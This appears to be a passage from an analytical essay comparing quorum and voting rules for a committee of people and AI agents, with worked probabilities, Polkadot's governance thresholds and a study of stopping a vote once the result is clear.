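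An operator that holds three seats would have a permanent veto and could demand favours for not using it. A limit on seats per operator would help. The committee should also drop its participation quorum. Cosmos, a blockchain network, has a 40% quorum and also lets 33.4% of the participating voting power veto a proposal, so opponents too few to veto may still do better by staying away.

### Counting everyone who joined

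Speaker Reed counted silent members who were in the chamber toward the quorum. A software version of his rule would count every agent that joins a meeting as present until the meeting ends, even if the agent disconnects. That rule would have defeated the walkout over the hosting contract, because all seven members had joined before three left.

The rule does not affect opponents who never join. With six supporters and three opponents, opponents who stay out from the start still block the motion 11.4% of the time. The committee could prevent this by treating its three agents as permanently present, but any two people would then complete the quorum of five. The rule also gives the chair an incentive to admit idle agents so that a poorly attended meeting is valid.

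### A compulsory vote with an "unsure" option

A committee can require every agent to answer yes, no or unsure. If an unsure answer counts toward the quorum but not toward the majority, an honest agent can leave the decision to others without putting the quorum at risk. Opponents of the motion who obey the rule count toward the quorum whatever they answer, so their best choice is to vote no, which blocks the motion 1.6% of the time.

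The meaning of "unsure" needs to be defined carefully. In October 2025 the developers of OpenWrt (2025), an open-source operating system for internet routers, argued about what a neutral vote means while changing a quorum they found too hard to reach. David Woodhouse thought a neutral voter was someone who had seen the motion and should count toward the quorum, but did not want to affect the arithmetic. Imre Kaloz replied that this ignored human psychology. In an example from another message, a motion with four votes for, two against and four neutral would fail under the proposed wording, so the neutral voters would have helped the opponents.

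An opponent can still fake a fault by sending a reply that the software cannot read. The committee could record such replies as unsure, but then an attacker who corrupted eight members' ballots could pass a motion by one vote to none. Requiring a minimum number of yes votes prevents this, so the rule works well with compulsory voting.

### A lower quorum at a second meeting

Suppose a missed quorum leads to a second meeting with a quorum of four. If attendance at the two meetings is independent, opponents who boycott the first and vote no at the second block the motion only 0.2% of the time (0.114 × 0.016). If the same supporters miss both meetings, opponents block it 1.6% of the time, no more often than if they had voted no at the first meeting. AI agents could hold the second meeting within the hour, while human committees may have to wait weeks.

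The rule gives supporters a reason to leave, which they didn't have before. Suppose four members support a motion and five oppose it, but one opponent is missing. If the supporters stay, the vote ties and the motion fails. If they leave, only four members remain, so the motion goes to the second meeting. There, the four supporters are enough for a quorum on their own, and they win if two opponents are missing, which happens about 8% of the time. A chair who favours the motion can improve those odds by choosing a date that is awkward for opponents.

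### Penalties

A fine must outweigh the gain from absence. A boycott by all three opponents raises their chance of blocking the motion by 9.8 percentage points. If they must decide before they know who will attend, a fine of about a tenth of what blocking is worth to each of them is enough. If they can first see that exactly four supporters have joined, they are certain to lose if they stay and certain to block the motion if they leave, so the fine must exceed the full value of blocking it.

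An honest agent that fails 10% of the time would pay such a fine about five times a year on a committee that votes weekly. A gradual penalty like Ethereum's inactivity leak would punish that agent less harshly than a fixed limit like Oregon's Measure 113.

Penalties for absence also give members a reason to attack one another's servers. A rival who takes an agent offline before a close vote removes its vote and gets its operator fined, and repeated attacks could cost the agent its seat. The committee should therefore fine the operator only after checking the logs, and let the operator show that somebody else caused the outage.

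### Counting only people toward the quorum

The committee of six people and three AI agents could require four people for a quorum and not count the agents. If all six people support a motion and all three agents oppose it, the agents gain nothing by disconnecting, because the motion fails 1.6% of the time whether they vote no or stay away.

The result is different if the opponents are one person and two agents, as in the walkout over the hosting contract. Only the five people who support the motion and the one who opposes it now count toward the quorum. If that one person stays away, the motion fails 8.1% of the time, even if the two agents stay and vote no. Under the original quorum, an opponent who left alone helped the other side. Counting only people stops agents from breaking the quorum but lets one person do it alone. An operator whose agents cannot break the quorum may therefore try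 to persuade a person to leave.

Agents can also gain power when few people attend. If four people attend and vote three to one against a motion, three agents can still pass it by four votes to three. The committee can prevent this by also requiring that more people vote yes than no.

This type of quorum also avoids disputes about whether an agent such as SKAI legally counts.

### Thresholds that move with turnout

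Instead of rejecting every decision with low turnout, a body can demand a larger majority. Polkadot, a blockchain whose token holders vote on changes to its software, used to do this under the name "adaptive quorum biasing". Indigo Protocol's *AQB & Minimum Quorum*, a guide for another network that uses the method, gives the formula. A proposal passes if

yes / √electorate > no / √(yes + no).

If a fraction t of the electorate votes and all votes have equal weight, a motion needs a yes share above 1 / (1 + √t) to pass. Kusama's *Governance V1*, the archived guide for Polkadot's sister network, gives thresholds of 66% at 25% turnout and 54% at 75% turnout. If 25 members of a body of 100 vote, a motion needs at least 17 yes votes to pass.

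When votes have equal weight, an extra no vote always makes the proposal harder to pass, so opponents gain nothing by staying away. But the formula gives little protection against decisions made by an almost empty meeting, because a single yes vote passes a proposal if nobody votes no. On a committee of nine, the formula always gives the same result as a simple majority.

The rule can go wrong when votes have different weights. Polkadot multiplies the votes of people who agree not to sell their tokens for a time, but its old formula measured turnout in tokens, without the multiplier. In an example from Kusama, 1,500 tokens exist. Holders of 600 tokens cast 600 yes votes, and a holder of 150 tokens casts 450 no votes by agreeing not to sell them for longer. The proposal fails because 600/√1,500 (15.5) is less than 450/√750 (16.4).

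A fourth person in the example, Ken, has 600 tokens and has not voted. Suppose he now votes no without locking his tokens, so they count for a tenth of their normal weight. He adds 60 no votes but raises turnout from 750 to 1,350 tokens. The second figure drops to 510/√1,350, or 13.9, and the proposal passes. Ken would have done better not to vote, even though the rule has no fixed turnout threshold.

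### Polkadot's falling thresholds

Polkadot's current system makes the thresholds depend on time instead of turnout. Gavin Wood, the network's co-founder, proposed it in 2022. A referendum normally has 28 days to meet two requirements, and according to Polkadot's guide it must keep meeting both for a set confirmation period:

- Approval is the yes share of all yes and no votes, with extra weight for locked tokens. The required share starts at 100% and falls to 50%.
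- Support is the share of all existing tokens that vote yes or abstain, without extra weight. The required share depends on how much power the proposal would use.

For the most powerful proposals, Polkadot requires 48.2% support at the end of the first day, along with more than 93.5% approval. The support requirement falls in a straight line to 25% on day 14, then almost to zero on day 28. A proposal with 10% support would not meet the requirement until about day 22. Urgent proposals endorsed by a body of technical experts need 20% support on the first day, and their requirement never falls below 5%.

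Votes against a proposal do not count as support, so opponents cannot push it over the support threshold by voting against it. The original plan in *Polkadot OpenGov* (Wood, 2022) counted only yes votes as support. Polkadot's current rule also counts abstentions, as OpenZeppelin's contract does, so an unsure voter who abstains can help a proposal pass.

Opponents may still gain by voting late. If new no votes push a proposal below a threshold during the confirmation period, the period has to start again. If this happens after day 28, the proposal fails at once. A large holder could stay silent for four weeks and then vote no when supporters have little time to respond. The confirmation period exists partly to stop a large holder from doing the reverse, suddenly voting yes to pass a proposal before others notice.

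### Stopping once the result is clear

If most votes arrive early, a body might not need to wait 28 days. In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (October 2026), Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova worked out when it should stop waiting. In their model, a planner wants to do what most of N voters prefer but does not know how many support the proposal, and at first considers every number from 0 to N equally likely. Votes arrive at random times, and each day the planner either adopts the side in the lead or accepts a penalty to wait for more votes.

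With seven voters and a count of three to one, for example, the leading side has a 13/14 chance of being the true majority. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the planner should stop once the lead passes a threshold that depends on both turnout and time. In their simplified version, if s people have voted and the lead is d votes, the planner stops on day t when

(d² / s) × N / (N − s) ≥ c(t).

The threshold c(t) falls to zero at the deadline, when the leading side wins. Lowering the tolerance for error raises c(t) on every earlier day.

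The rule was tested on Polkadot's records. Of 1,824 referendums between June 2023 and October 2025, 952 were suitable. The earlier half were used to set the rule, and 466 later referendums were then replayed vote by vote to test it. The table shows how often stopping early gave a different result from waiting for the deadline.

| Error tolerance | Different result | Median time saved |
|---|---|---|
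| 10% | 11.6% | 22.0 days |
| 5% | 5.2% | 20.0 days |
| 2% | 1.7% | 15.0 days |
| 1% | 1.3% | 11.5 days |

At the 2% tolerance, the rule decided the median referendum on day 10.8 of 28, after 60% of its eventual voters had taken part. Under the rule's formula, if 95 accounts had voted by then, a count of about 71 to 24 would be enough to end the vote. On day 25, with 156 votes, 86 to 70 would be enough.

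Bhatt and colleagues use the majority of accounts at the deadline as their comparison, but Polkadot decides referendums by weighted tokens, and the two results disagreed in about 17% of referendums. They also set N at 496, the highest turnout in the earlier half, so the model excludes token holders who never vote.

The model's main limitation for studying strategic absence is that it takes the arrival of votes as given and assumes that the people who have voted so far are a fair sample of everyone who might vote. If four members of a committee of nine vote yes and nobody votes no, the chance under the model that most members support the motion is 251/252, or 99.6%. But if the other five are opponents who have stayed away, most members oppose it. Their boycott would not block the motion, because the rule has no minimum turnout. However, the paper does not show that the rule still finds the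 majority's preference when one side boycotts or delays its votes.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a minority might wait until the threshold has fallen and then vote together, or that one side might vote early to end the referendum before the other arrives. They propose laboratory experiments, and suggest inviting randomly chosen groups to vote in turn, so that the order of voting is unrelated to people's views. An agent could still ignore its turn, so a test should include agents that are free to do that.

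### What should happen when nothing is decided?

A default of no change is harmful if the old hosting contract expires tonight. The committee could reverse the default, so that a renewal or an urgent repair goes ahead if it misses its quorum, but then supporters, rather than opponents, can gain by staying away. Suppose four members want a repair, five oppose it and the participation quorum is five. If the four vote, they win only when at least two opponents are missing, about 8% of the time. If they stay away, the repair goes ahead when even one opponent is missing, 41% of the time.

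A temporary default is safer. The old contract could continue for 30 days, perhaps at a higher price, so that members who boycott gain a month at most. The committee should allow only one extension, or opponents could keep the old contract going by boycotting every month. After that, one person could decide. But if everyone knows which company that person prefers, members who prefer the same company have a reason to boycott, so the committee should choose the person by lot after the second missed quorum.

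Polkadot rejects a proposal that isn't approved within the 28 days. This default suits most changes to software that already works. For emergencies, Wood's design lets voters cancel a faulty proposal through a faster procedure. The technical experts can also shorten the timetable for an urgent repair, but they cannot approve it themselves.

Polkadot's earlier system put the burden on opponents when its elected council unanimously backed a proposal. At 25% turnout, opponents needed about two thirds of the votes to stop it. Interlay, another blockchain project, made this the normal rule for proposals from the public. The rule is reasonable when delay is usually worse than a mistake, but it helps proposers who rely on voters not paying attention.

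The council also had a rule for individual missing votes. If a member failed to vote in time, the software copied the vote of a "prime member", chosen from the election results. According to Kusama, the rule was meant to stop members from using silence as a soft yes or no. On the committee of nine, a boycott could not succeed if the prime member supported the motion, because the opponents' missing votes would become yes votes. But the rule would also reward anyone who took opponents offline. If the prime member opposed the motion, missing supporters would become no votes, and the motion would fail 11.4% of the time.

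The wording of a motion can decide which side benefits from the default, whatever the default is. If too few members attend, "Shall we renew the contract?" and "Shall we end the contract?" lead to opposite results. The committee should therefore fix the default for each type of decision before anyone proposes a motion.

### The rules compared

For a committee that mixes people and AI agents, an approval quorum of four with a recorded "unsure" option is probably the best general choice. It removes the gain from staying away without making the motion much easier to block, and the committee doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. Decisions that could seriously harm a minority may justify a rejection quorum as well. In the table, protection of minorities covers both outnumbered opponents and members who miss a poorly attended meeting.

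| Rule | Gain from absence | Protection of minorities | Room for honest abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation quorum of five | Yes, if opponents leave together | Good, but partly through walkouts | Good if abstainers count as present |
| No quorum | None | Poor; one yes vote can decide | Good |
| Approval quorum of five | None | Strong; most members must agree | Poor; "unsure" works as a no |
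| Approval quorum of four | None | Moderate | Fair; some members can be unsure |
| Rejection quorum of three | None without a participation quorum | Strong for opponents who vote | Good |
| Remote voting and substitutes | Very small if failures are independent | Little change | Little change |
| Counting everyone who joined | Remains for opponents who never join | Weaker; walkouts stop working | Good |
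| Compulsory vote with "unsure" | None if members obey | Poor without a minimum number of yes votes | Very good |
| Second meeting with a quorum of four | None for opponents, some for supporters | Moderate | Good |
| Penalties | None if large enough | Little change | Poor if the committee also fines doubt |
| Quorum of four people | None for agents, some for people | Good for people, weaker for agents | Good for agents |
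| Threshold that moves with turnout | None if votes have equal weight | Weak on a small committee | Good |
| Polkadot's falling thresholds | None, but voting late can pay | Strong early, weaker later | Fair; an abstention can help a proposal pass |
| Stopping on a clear lead | Untested against boycotts | Weak if opponents vote late | Good if abstainers are a fair sample |
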